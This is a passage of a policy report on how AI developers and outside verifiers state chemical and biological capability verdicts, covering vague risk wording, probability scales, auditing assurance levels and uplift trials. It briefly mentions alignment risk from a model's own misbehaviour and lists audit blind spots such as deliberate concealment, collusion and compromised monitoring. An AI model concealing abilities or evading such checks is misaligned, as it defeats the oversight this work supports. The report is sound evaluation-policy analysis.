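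Anthropic's strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might be above the threshold came from an exercise on a defensive problem in plant biology. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in the field, each worked for 16 hours with a partner skilled in using language models. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility, and expert graders estimated that the work would otherwise have taken 40 to 95 working days. Anthropic infers that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But there were only six teams, and Anthropic describes none that worked without the model, so it is hard to know how large that advantage would have been without it. Experts who tested the model on hazardous subjects also called it the strongest they had evaluated, and several said that it did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist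 consultant.

The evidence on the other side was that the model rarely produced ideas reviewers considered new, and that it showed poor judgment. It carried out plans despite having found flaws in them, and gave optimistic timelines that reviewers repeatedly made it withdraw. Anthropic added that models generally do worse in real work than in tests, and that getting the best from one still takes a lot of expertise.

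It also lists as a limitation that it could not test in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work. This limitation is different in kind, because a lack of evidence about the designs is not evidence that they would fail. gentic.news argues that such gaps in measurement push verdicts towards "not crossed", which seems right. The bias depends on where the burden of proof lies. For CB-1, Anthropic writes that it would put Mythos 5 above the threshold "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". For CB-2, by contrast, the model stays below the threshold until the evidence shows that it has crossed. If Anthropic had asked whether it could rule out the CB-2 capability, the kind of question it asked about Opus 4 in 2025, the answer might well have been no.

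The choice is defensible. Novel weapons are a higher bar, and if Anthropic put every impressive model above CB-2, the threshold would soon mean as little as CB-1 does now. The company also added safeguards without first concluding that a model had crossed the threshold. It blocked much advanced biology research in Fable 5 and began a programme to give vetted users access to the blocked abilities.

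Someone told only whether the model was above or below the threshold would miss most of what Anthropic thought important. In the card, the company describes the model as "near the border" of the threshold, and the judgment as much less clear than for earlier models. It thinks the model may already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas, and that a determined, sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting access to the unsafeguarded capabilities, for instance by stealing the model. A capability threshold does not address that last risk, because it concerns only what a model can do.

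Anthropic's later decisions show that it needs a finer scale than the one it publishes. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that the company's filters send blocked biology requests to Claude Opus 5 because that model is less capable in biology. Yet in July Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same two verdicts as Fable 5, treating it as CB-1 and not CB-2. In the autumn it gave the same verdicts to Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, but only Opus 5.5 got the broader biology safeguards.

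Some of these verdicts are also inferred from verdicts on stronger models. Anthropic ran only automated tests on Haiku 5.5, estimated that it was much less capable than three other models, and concluded that it could not be above CB-2 because those models were not. The argument is sound if the ranking is right, which it probably is for a small model. But Haiku 5.5 scored higher than two larger models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, on one part of one test, so the ranking does not hold for every skill. The published verdict is the same whether Anthropic ran a full set of expert trials or reasoned from a stronger model.

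### What a verdict gives away and what it sets in motion

A statement that a model is above or below a threshold reveals very little. It gives no totals from which someone could calculate withheld results by subtraction, and it names no branch of biology. A misuser learns at most that the model is worth trying to obtain, which matters mainly for models that anyone can download. A series of these statements over several years would show roughly when a model first had a capability, but outsiders could work that out anyway from the developer's growing precautions.

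Thresholds are also attractive because they can settle in advance what the developer will do. A company that has promised certain safeguards at a certain level can't easily decide, a week before a launch, that the result is less worrying than it looks. For example, assigning OpenAI's High level to a model activates a set of protections.

In practice, a model's level does not fully determine its protections. OpenAI treats both GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as High. It runs automated monitors that block dangerous answers from its flagship models in real time, but it does not do this for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, where it relies mainly on vetting the organisations that use the model. That may be just as safe, but a reader who knows only the level cannot tell which protections are in place. Anthropic added protections against novel weapons to Fable 5 even though it placed the model below its threshold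 for such weapons.

*Section 2*, a set of published notes on an earlier Claude system card, also records that the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. These assessments can take in mixed evidence like Anthropic's on Mythos 5, but they give outsiders fewer fixed commitments to hold the company to.

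Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds on its tests to flag that a model may reach one of its critical capability levels before the next round of testing. A model can trigger an alert while remaining below the critical level, and readers who learn this know that it is close. This reveals almost nothing sensitive, only that the model is in a band just under the critical level. If Anthropic had published an alert threshold for CB-2, its verdict on Mythos 5 would have included "near the border", and readers would not have had to find that in a document of more than 300 pages.

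### Who draws the line, and whether it stays put

The thresholds themselves are vague. CB-1 depends on what counts as helping someone "significantly", which has no numerical definition. Individual tests do have numerical thresholds, but a model can fall below one for a reason as trivial as its writing style. Anthropic regards a score above 0.80 on two long planning tasks as notable. Mythos 5 scored 0.91 on one and 0.77 on the other, where its predecessor had scored 0.81. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers, which left out small steps that earned marks, and does not treat it as a real loss of ability. This explanation is plausible and led to the more cautious reading.

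Thresholds can also change. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' terms and policies, describes a change to CB-2 reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which came out on 28 May 2026, twelve days before the card for Mythos 5. The earlier wording concerned help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new wording requires a model to replace world-leading specialists from start to finish. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and it may be one if the company had always applied the threshold that way. But a model that materially raises an expert team's chances of success looks closer to the earlier wording than to the new one. Someone who knows only that Mythos 5 is "below CB-2" cannot tell whether it would have been below CB-2 as worded a few months before.

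In all these cases the company that set the threshold also chose the tests, interpreted the results and decided whether the model had crossed it. Outsiders can check only part of that work. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, examined the public evidence on the model that followed Mythos 5 and agreed with Anthropic that it probably had not crossed CB-2. The agreement carries some weight because the reviewers were willing to criticise. They noted that the verdict may have rested on fewer than ten experts, of whom only three assessed chemical weapons, and that one automated test may have given the model too little computing time. But they relied on Anthropic's own account of its results, so they could find weaknesses in the reasoning but not in the data. They were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside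 check of its chemical and biological findings, although it had given outside testers a version of the model to test for other risks.

Independent verifiers that get access tend not to say whether a model crosses the developer's threshold. SecureBio's public summary compares GPT-6.2 Astra with earlier models but does not place it in one of OpenAI's levels. SecureBio thus avoids endorsing a threshold it did not set, but readers get no outside opinion on OpenAI's classification. Shared vocabulary can also confuse readers. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 reports SecureBio's conclusion that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". OpenAI treated that model as High, one level below Critical, so a hurried reader could easily think that the two organizations disagreed about the level.

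A verifier judging a model against a developer's threshold could first quote the threshold's definition and its date. If the wording had changed since the last model, the verifier could give a verdict under both versions, much as it would rescore an old model after dropping some tasks. For Mythos 5, this would have added one sentence and revealed nothing about any test.

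## Words for degrees of risk and confidence

Verifiers that decline to say whether a model is above or below a developer's threshold usually describe the danger in words such as "limited", "modest" or "low". Such words can tell readers more than a yes or no, but many are so vague that verifiers can later claim they fit almost any finding.

Suppose the invented verifier writes that its model gives novices "no meaningful uplift" after a trial in which 10 of 40 novices succeeded with the model and 6 of 40 with internet search alone. A year later, a larger trial finds that the model doubles novices' success rate, from 15% to 30%. The verifier could honestly reply that the rate is still too low to matter, that the new volunteers had more training or time, or that the comparison group should also have had textbooks, because its original statement didn't specify what success rate would matter, how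 much training and time the novices had, or what resources the comparison group used. "Mild uplift" has the same weakness. "Low risk" is worse, because risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, and the phrase gives neither, nor any period of time. Neither ten years without an attack nor a single attack would show whether the claim was correct, since unlikely events sometimes happen.

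### What the wording leaves out

A claim about uplift is definite only if readers know who gets the help, what they would otherwise use, which task they attempt and how large the gain is. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". The study gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students either internet access alone or internet access plus GPT-4. The model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Readers can use these figures to judge whether "mild" is the right word, but later statements often give less detail.

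| Statement | Who gets help | Compared with what | On which task | How large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-4, January 2024: "at most a mild uplift" | Biologists with doctorates; students | Internet alone | Written planning tasks | 0.88 and 0.25 points out of 10 |
| CAISI on GPT-5.5, April 2026: no "broad increase" | Biology experts | GPT-5 without safeguards | Unnamed security scenarios | Not stated |
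| OpenAI on GPT-5.5, April 2026: "only modest improvement" | Nobody, since the model worked alone | GPT-5.4 | Biochemistry questions | 1.35 percentage points |
| SecureBio on GPT-5.5, April 2026: "likely limits uplift" | Novices, undefined | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic on Opus 5, July 2026: risk "low but still not negligible" | People with basic technical training | Not stated | Making and using a known weapon | Not stated |

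CAISI's finding, reported in OpenAI's system card, is better than most because it includes a baseline. But "broad" is vague. A sharp rise in one narrow field would be consistent with no broad increase, and an attacker may need only that field.

OpenAI called the increase in score "modest", and it had decided before the test that a 30% jump between models would call for further investigation. The score rose only from 30.97% for GPT-5.4 to 32.32% for GPT-5.5. But the limit is ambiguous, because 30% could mean percentage points or a relative increase. GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with more computing power behind each answer, scored 39.26%. That is about 8 percentage points above GPT-5.4, well inside the limit, but it is a relative increase of 27%, which is close to the limit. OpenAI subtracted one score from the other, which suggests that it meant percentage points. If so, the score could have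 almost doubled, to 60%, without triggering the investigation.

### SecureBio's sentence about novices and experts

SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 usually discussed sensitive topics in general terms and withheld practical detail. SecureBio judged that this "likely limits uplift for novice actors, but may uplift experienced actors". That judgement is careful and probably true, and would be very hard to contradict.

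"Limits" implies a comparison between the model and the same model without its refusals. Novices might gain a great deal over internet search and still gain less than they would from a model that refused nothing, so a trial showing large uplift would not contradict the sentence. SecureBio also tested no novices, so the judgment is a reasonable inference rather than a measurement. Three scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience talked with the model and inferred what a beginner would miss from what it withheld.

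The second half of the claim uses "may", so SecureBio would not have been wrong whether experts gained nothing or gained enormously. SecureBio then names three kinds of help that experienced people might get. These details give the claim some substance, but by the reasoning about attention hazards, they are also the part most likely to interest readers with harmful intentions.

The rest of the document is much more definite. It gives the dates of access, the version tested and scores with margins of error. It also discloses that some refusals still contained useful information and that SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get past the refusals. These details explain why the sentence includes "likely", but a legislator who reads only that sentence in a briefing will not see them.

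### How readers understand "likely"

Sherman Kent, who helped to found analysis at the CIA, described the trouble with such words in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office had written that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A State Department official asked him what odds he had in mind. Kent said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ran from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20.

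Kent proposed a table that assigned probabilities to words. "Almost certain" would mean 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" 75%, give or take about 12. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change later adopted a similar scale, in which "likely" means a probability above 66% and "very unlikely" one below 10%.

Publishing a scale that defines probability words does not ensure that readers interpret them as intended. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) describes an experiment in which 223 volunteers read 13 sentences from the panel's work and estimated the probability that each conveyed. Their estimates were closer to 50% than the panel's definitions, even among those who had the table of definitions in front of them. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around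 the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reports the same pattern among 10,792 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared next to the word in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)".

A verifier should print the range each time it uses one of these terms, because a definition in an appendix is not enough. The experiments also suggest that readers will overestimate a risk described as "very unlikely". It is harder to judge how they read "very low risk", because that phrase usually has no official meaning to compare their reading with.

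### From "very low" to "low" at Anthropic

Anthropic's ratings of what it calls alignment risk show how little two neighbouring words differ. Alignment risk is the risk of harm from a model's own misbehaviour, without human misuse. It is distinct from the risk of biological weapons, but Anthropic uses the same scale of words for both.

In June 2026, the summary of the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 rated this risk "low", while a later section rated it "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary sixteen days after publication. An outsider could not have worked out from the evidence in the card which word was wrong. In July, Anthropic's card for Opus 5 rated the risk "very low, but higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview", so the same label now covered two different levels of risk. Anthropic then raised the rating to "low" in its 14 August Risk Report on all its models,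 and the September cards for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 also use "low".

The biological rating also changed. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of online notes, Anthropic's April card for Mythos Preview called the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". By July the wording was "low but still not negligible". In August Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological-weapons help had not run on chats with its contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) puts the number of chats at 133 million. A blogger's reading of the disclosure, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes the change in the biological rating as retroactive and as a result of this gap. Anthropic deserves credit for changing the word, but it had never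 published a definition of "very low" that required the change. Another company could have learned the same fact and kept its rating.

Readers can easily lose the distinction. In February, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported the rating as "low, but not negligible". The change that Anthropic announced six months later was only the removal of "very".

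Vague ratings also make outside review less effective. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had access to some unpublished material when it examined Anthropic's claim that the risk from automated research was "very low". In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim. This is a serious criticism of the report's argument, but METR could not have shown the rating itself to be false without first deciding what "very low" meant.

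### Likelihood and confidence

Anthropic changed its alignment rating in August because it had become less sure of its estimate, not because it had found its models to be more dangerous. The company explains that the new rating "reflects our increased uncertainty" after incidents during cybersecurity tests.

American intelligence agencies are supposed to keep likelihood and confidence separate. Their analytic standard, *Intelligence Community Directive 203* (2015), applies likelihood to the event and confidence to the analyst's evidence and reasoning. For example, someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and seen 500 heads can give the next toss a 50% chance of heads with high confidence. Someone handed an unfamiliar coin by a magician might also say 50%, but with very little confidence, and a few tosses could change their mind. The directive sets seven bands for likelihood, from 1–5%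 up to 95–99%, and forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence.

Low confidence can legitimately raise the estimate of a small probability. Suppose a verifier is 90% sure that the yearly chance of some catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, but allows a 10% chance that it has misunderstood the model and that the true figure is 1 in 100. Its overall estimate is about 1 in 900. If an incident raises its doubt from 10% to 30%, the overall estimate becomes about 1 in 330, although neither yearly figure has changed. Anthropic may have moved from "very low" to "low" for this reason, in which case the change was sound.

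Readers need to know whether the verifier has become less certain or the model more dangerous, because more doubt calls for better tests and a more dangerous model calls for stronger safeguards. In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2015) study the 2011 debate over whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan, in which officials' estimates ran from 30 or 40% to 95%. They argue that such a range can always be reduced to a single figure, and that a statement of confidence is most useful when it indicates how far new information might shift that figure. For example, a verifier could write that its estimate is 10%, and that a planned laboratory trial could move it as low as 3% or as high as 40%.

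The directive's bands do not suit catastrophes very well. The chances that matter for biological weapons may all fall below the lowest band, where the scale does not distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000. Bands that each cover a factor of ten would separate them. A verifier also has to specify which scale it is using, because "very unlikely" means 5–20% on the American scale and less than 10% on the climate panel's.

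### Rewriting an elastic sentence

The invented verifier can turn its original claim into one that evidence could contradict, a step at a time.

1. "The model gives no meaningful uplift."
2. "The model gives people without laboratory training no meaningful uplift over internet search."
3. "On our stand-in task, the model raises the success rate of people without laboratory training by less than 20 percentage points over internet search."
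4. "We put the probability of statement 3 at about 85%."
5. "Our confidence in that figure is low, because it rests on one trial with 80 people. We will withdraw statement 3 if a trial of the same version on the same task, with at least 400 people in each group, shows a gain clearly above 20 points."

The second version makes clear who is meant and what the comparison is. The third replaces "meaningful" with a figure, which the verifier should choose before the trial and be ready to defend. The first version also concealed how uncertain the result is. The observed gain was 10 points, but with only 40 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 27. The verifier therefore can't state the third version without qualification, so the fourth gives the odds that the data roughly support. Testing properly for the absence of an effect is part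 of designing uplift trials.

A specific finding can now contradict the claim. If 45% of the novices in the larger trial succeeded with the model and 15% with search alone, the gain would be 30 percentage points, plus or minus about 6, and the verifier would have to withdraw the claim. That would not make 85% an unreasonable estimate, since about one in seven claims held at 85% should turn out to be false. Readers can judge whether a verifier's probabilities are accurate only from a long series of such statements.

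All five versions reveal about the same small amount of information, because the task is harmless and the verifier does not describe it. For a hazardous task, the verifier could replace "our stand-in task" with "task 3 of our registered set" and withhold the description. The claim about the real task would then depend on how closely the stand-in resembles it. The verifier should include a sentence on that resemblance, because a critic will raise it first.

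### The objection that numbers are falsely precise

Many analysts dislike replacing words such as "probably" with numbers. They object that a figure such as 85% looks like a measurement when it is a judgment, and that readers may trust it more than they would trust "probably". For an event that has never happened, such as a mass-casualty attack that depended on a chatbot, there is no past frequency from which to calculate a probability.

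In *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (2012), Friedman and Zeckhauser draw on nearly 400 declassified American intelligence estimates to argue that analysts too often try to eliminate uncertainty when their job is to assess it. Someone who writes "probably" has some range of odds in mind, as Kent's colleagues did. The word hides that range from the reader without making the judgment any less uncertain. A numerical estimate doesn't have to be precise and can be a range, such as "between 75% and 95%".

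There is also evidence that the detail in numerical judgments can be informative. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), by Friedman, Baker, Zeckhauser and colleagues, reports that rounding 888,328 forecasts about world politics into the coarse bands that verbal scales imply made them consistently less accurate.

The result applies only partly to attestations. Those forecasters answered questions that events soon settled, and many of them had practice and feedback. A verifier predicting the outcome of a repeated trial is in a similar position and should give a number. A verifier estimating the yearly chance of a catastrophe lacks these advantages, so the objection would apply to a figure like 0.13%. A range such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000" would be more honest, and where even a range is guesswork, the verifier can use words with stated definitions instead.

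Anthropic used defined grades when it asked experts to rate how much Mythos 5.1 had helped them. On its scale, 0 means no help beyond textbooks or a simple web search, 2 means saving an expert meaningful time, and 4 means rare insight comparable to that of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median was 2. Of the three chemists, two thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it 0. The grades made this disagreement visible, whereas a summary such as "moderately useful" would have hidden it. They also allowed Anthropic to write that no expert had yet scored a model at the level of a world-leading expert, a claim that a single rating of 4 would overturn.

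## Reasonable and limited assurance, borrowed from auditing

Probability ranges and expert grades describe what a verifier concluded. Auditors also label how much work they did to reach a conclusion. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for professional accountants, recognises two levels, reasonable assurance and limited assurance. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) sets the rules for checks on things other than past financial accounts, such as a sustainability report or a company's claim to have obeyed a law. A newer standard for sustainability reports, ISSA 5000, keeps both levels, and the board has issued a separate extract for each, according to acts.co.za's *IAASB Releases ISSA 5000 Extracts for Sustainability Assurance* (2025).

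An auditor who gives reasonable assurance states a positive opinion, for example that a report is accurate in all material respects. With limited assurance, the auditor states only that nothing in their work led them to believe the report was materially wrong.

The two levels differ in how much engagement risk the auditor accepts. Engagement risk is the chance of approving information that is materially wrong, like the miss rate of a threshold test. The auditor must reduce it to an "acceptably low level" for reasonable assurance and can accept more for limited assurance. The IAASB puts no figure on either and thinks the level usually cannot be quantified. Limited assurance must raise readers' confidence by clearly more than an inconsequential amount, and it can range from just above that minimum to just below reasonable assurance. Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because auditors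 test samples and use judgment.

### How the work differs

An auditor giving limited assurance concentrates on the areas where errors are likely. The auditor mainly questions staff and checks the totals for odd patterns, perhaps using quarterly figures where a fuller engagement would use monthly ones. If a figure looks strange, a plausible explanation from staff may be enough. For reasonable assurance, the auditor assesses the risk of error, examines the company's internal controls, and tests whether those controls work if the conclusion relies on them.

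Two rules keep auditors from using limited assurance to avoid problems they find. An auditor who notices something suggesting a material error must keep investigating until they can say whether the error is real. And an auditor who set out to give reasonable assurance cannot switch to limited assurance because there turned out to be too little evidence.

Both levels of assurance need suitable criteria for the auditor to judge against. Different auditors applying them in similar circumstances should get reasonably consistent results, and readers must be able to find out what the criteria are. Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, which depends on whether a model can "significantly help" someone, would have trouble qualifying. Criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, so a verifier cannot make up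 for a vague threshold by offering only limited assurance. Secret tasks are a smaller obstacle, since the verifier can publish the threshold, the scoring rule and a general definition of the tasks.

An error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the people who rely on the report. The test is the same at both levels of assurance because it depends on those people's needs. The invented verifier's threshold is 130 tasks out of 200, and the model solved 124, so mis-scoring six tasks could reverse the verdict. The same six mistakes would be immaterial if the model had solved 60.

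The standard also requires at least three parties. For AI models, these are the developer responsible for the model, the verifier who examines it and the outside reader who relies on the result. The IAASB uses "attestation engagement" more narrowly than this report uses "attestation". In an attestation engagement, someone other than the auditor does the measuring, as when METR reviewed Anthropic's report on automated research. When SecureBio runs its own tests, the work is closer to what the IAASB calls a direct engagement, for which auditors have to adapt the standard.

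### Both conclusions for the invented verifier

Suppose the verifier wants to tell readers that a model solves fewer than 65% of tasks of a defined kind. With reasonable assurance, it would write:

> In our opinion, version 3 of the model, with its safeguards off, solves fewer than 65% of tasks of the kind defined in our published criteria.

With limited assurance, it would write:

> Based on the work described below, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that version 3 of the model, with its safeguards off, solves 65% or more of such tasks. We did less work than reasonable assurance requires, so the level of assurance is substantially lower.

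The standard requires a statement to the same effect as the last sentence, along with a summary of the work. The IAASB has no rules for testing AI models, but the work might be divided like this.

| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 50 | About 1,000 |
| Elicitation | The developer's recommended prompts | Several methods, until a second team can no longer raise the score |
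| Identity of the model | The developer's word | The verifier's own check against the released version |
| Scoring | One grader, who asks about odd results | Two graders who work separately |
| Leaked tasks | Questions to the staff who store them | Tests of whether the model has seen them |

A model that scores 62% is only three points below the threshold, so the verifier needs about 1,000 tasks to reduce the margin of error to three points.

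A model with a true success rate of 70% is above the threshold, but on 50 tasks it would score below 65% by luck about 22% of the time. A verifier that cleared every such score would miss the model that often. On 1,000 tasks this would happen less than once in 1,000 attempts. The duty to investigate warning signs makes up much of the difference. If the verifier runs more tasks whenever a model solves between 28 and 32 of the 50, it clears the 70% model immediately only about 1% of the time. These figures cover only luck. If the verifier prompts the model badly, running 1,000 tasks instead of 50 won't correct the error.

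The verifier's result of 124 out of 200 supports neither conclusion. The true rate could be as high as 69%, which rules out the positive opinion. A score this close to the threshold is also a warning sign that obliges an auditor to do more work. If the verifier has no more tasks, under the standard it must qualify its conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw.

### The AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for independent audits of the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Its dates for when the levels could become feasible are estimates made that month, and the last two depend on large investments starting soon after.

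| Level | Typical length | What the auditors do | What they could still miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Test several versions of one system, with filters on and off; read some internal documents | Abilities that take sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Interview staff; repeat some of the company's own tests; check that the tested model is the deployed one | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
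| AAL-3, high | Several years | Examine any model, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Collusion; compromised monitoring tools | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Send in several independent teams, inspect sites without warning and verify the hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They recommend it as the minimum for developers of frontier models, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 engagement costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 engagement $1 million or more. They concede that some other fields would not count AAL-1 work as an audit. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra, which lasted 18 days and included access to versions with and without safeguards, comes closest to AAL-1.

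"Limited" means something slightly different in the AALs. The IAASB's levels describe how likely the auditor is to be wrong about one defined statement, while the AALs also describe how much of the company the auditors examined and how much they had to trust it. The invented verifier could run 1,000 tasks with excellent elicitation and remain at AAL-1, because it took the developer's word for which model it was testing. A reader who saw only "AAL-1" would underrate the testing, and "reasonable assurance" alone might lead a reader to assume that the verifier had checked for deception. A verifier should therefore state both how thoroughly it tested the claim and what it accepted on trust.

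The sample conclusion for AAL-1 is in the negative form. After three weeks of testing, the auditors "found no evidence" that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The AAL-2 sample gives a positive but narrower conclusion, that the auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it had followed its release procedure.

### Whether readers notice the difference

In *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels*, Low and Boo (2012) gave people either a limited or a reasonable assurance report, some versions of which included sentences contrasting the two levels. Without those sentences, readers could not tell the levels apart. When only the limited report included them, as the rules required, only readers who already knew about assurance could tell the difference. When both reports included them, less informed readers could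 too.

Describing the work done seems to help much less. *Communicating Assurance Using Practitioner-Customized Procedures* (Vera-Muñoz, Gaynor and Kinney, 2020) tested reports on greenhouse gas emissions that either included or explicitly excluded a procedure essential for reasonable assurance. The change had no significant effect on readers' confidence. This counts against the IAASB's approach, which relies on readers to work out from the summary of work how much assurance a limited conclusion gives.

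Readers may notice that limited assurance is weaker and still trust it too much. In *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) showed an invented company's report on its water use to 110 experienced auditors and 117 MBA students, who stood in for small investors. Participants rated their confidence in the report on an 11-point scale.

| Assurance on the report | Auditors' confidence | Students' confidence |
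|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 7.52 | 7.38 |
| Limited | 5.80 | 6.49 |

The two groups agreed about reasonable assurance, but the students lowered their confidence for limited assurance only about half as much as the auditors did. The evidence for that difference is moderate, because it is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which the researchers used because they had predicted the direction. Bhaskar and colleagues also acknowledge that the auditors' confidence is a benchmark rather than the truth. On the other hand, participants had to answer questions about the assurance level correctly before they could continue, and few readers of a news story about an AI model will have studied the wording so closely.

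Overconfidence in limited assurance matters more if most companies buy that kind. Fewer than 10% of large American companies that report on sustainability choose reasonable assurance. Ceres, a non-profit that works with investors, warns that limited assurance may give "a false sense of comfort". Developers who could choose the level of assurance for their own models would have a similar reason to buy the cheaper statement.

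### Where the analogy breaks down

Financial auditors work with accounting rules that thousands of companies share, but verifiers of biological capability have no comparable standards. The Frontier Model Forum observes that, without technical standards for testing frontier models, assessors design and analyse their studies differently, which makes the results hard to compare. Two competent verifiers could reach opposite verdicts on the same model because they used different tasks and thresholds. Under the IAASB's rules, criteria that allow this are not reliable enough for either reasonable or limited assurance.

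An auditor's successor can also go back to the same invoices and bank statements. A second verifier who reruns a test may get different answers, since models do not always respond the same way, and the tested version may no longer exist. But verifiers can keep transcripts of the original answers and records of how they scored them. The IAASB requires auditors to keep enough documentation for an experienced colleague with no connection to the job to understand what they did and why. A verifier could meet that requirement now, even if the colleague needed security vetting to see the file.

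Legal liability is harder to copy. An auditor who signs a false opinion risks a lawsuit as well as a damaged reputation, and both groups in the water-use experiment thought this risk was greater with reasonable assurance than with limited assurance. The stronger opinion is worth more partly because the auditor risks more by giving it. AI verifiers have no licence that could be revoked. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme, and an oversight body that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the regulator that inspects the auditors of American public companies.

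The negative form also suits accounts better than it suits inability claims. Accounts contain many separate assertions, so if many are wrong, an auditor who samples them has a fair chance of finding errors. A dangerous ability may show up only under one kind of prompting, so finding nothing in a short search is weak evidence that the model lacks it. The Forum lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence among the common flaws in safety arguments. "Nothing came to our attention" encourages that mistake, because someone could write it after searching for only an hour, and headlines will probably report it as "experts find model safe".

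### What a stated level is still good for

The labels can still be useful despite these problems, though verifiers should limit what they claim. The experiments suggest that informed readers can use the distinction and that a plain contrast between the two levels helps everyone else, so a verifier should put that contrast beside the conclusion at both levels. It could write, "This was a three-week check. A full examination would have taken longer and might have found abilities that we missed." Readers may also come to understand the labels better over time. Recent research cited by Bhaskar and colleagues found that the gap between auditors and investors over ordinary financial audits has been narrowing.

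The label also constrains the verifier. A verifier that announces the level before testing cannot present an inconclusive full examination as a reassuring limited one, and it must follow up on warning signs. A vetted expert who later reviews the file can judge whether the work matched the label. None of this reveals anything about the tasks, and a level fixed in advance reveals nothing about the result.

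Verifiers should be careful with the accountants' terms, because the IAASB forbids anyone to claim compliance with its standard without meeting all the relevant requirements, including rules on independence and quality control at least as strict as the accounting profession's. A verifier that cannot meet them can still use the two forms of conclusion and define its own levels of assurance.

The invented verifier can also give separate conclusions on separate points, which the standard allows. It has good evidence for its count but poor evidence for what the count implies, so it could write: "In our opinion, the model solved 124 of our 200 registered tasks under the conditions listed below. We give no assurance that it would solve fewer than 65% of other tasks of the same kind."

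## Comparisons with internet search: reporting uplift trials without the tasks

The invented verifier can vouch for the 124 tasks its model solved, but that count does not show whether the model would help a person do anything. To measure uplift, researchers usually run a randomised trial, like those used to test drugs. They randomly assign volunteers to two groups and give both the same task. One group can use the model and the internet, and the other can use only the internet. Random assignment should make the groups about equally skilled and motivated, so if the group with the model does better by more than luck would explain, the model is probably the cause.

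An uplift trial needs a second group that uses only internet search. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., 2025) describes an early exercise in which small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack. Its organisers concluded that such models would make very dangerous agents widely accessible. But no group did the exercise with only a search engine, so nobody could tell what the chatbots had added.

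Researchers also need to choose one main outcome before they start. A trial with several tasks, two ways of treating dropouts and a few measures of speed allows dozens of comparisons, and some will favour the model by chance.

The word "uplift" can mislead. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), leading organisations define it in contradictory ways. RAND has used it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, while OpenAI has used it for the gain of one model version over another. The word also implies an improvement, although a trial can find that people did worse with the model.

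### What 10 successes against 6 can rule out

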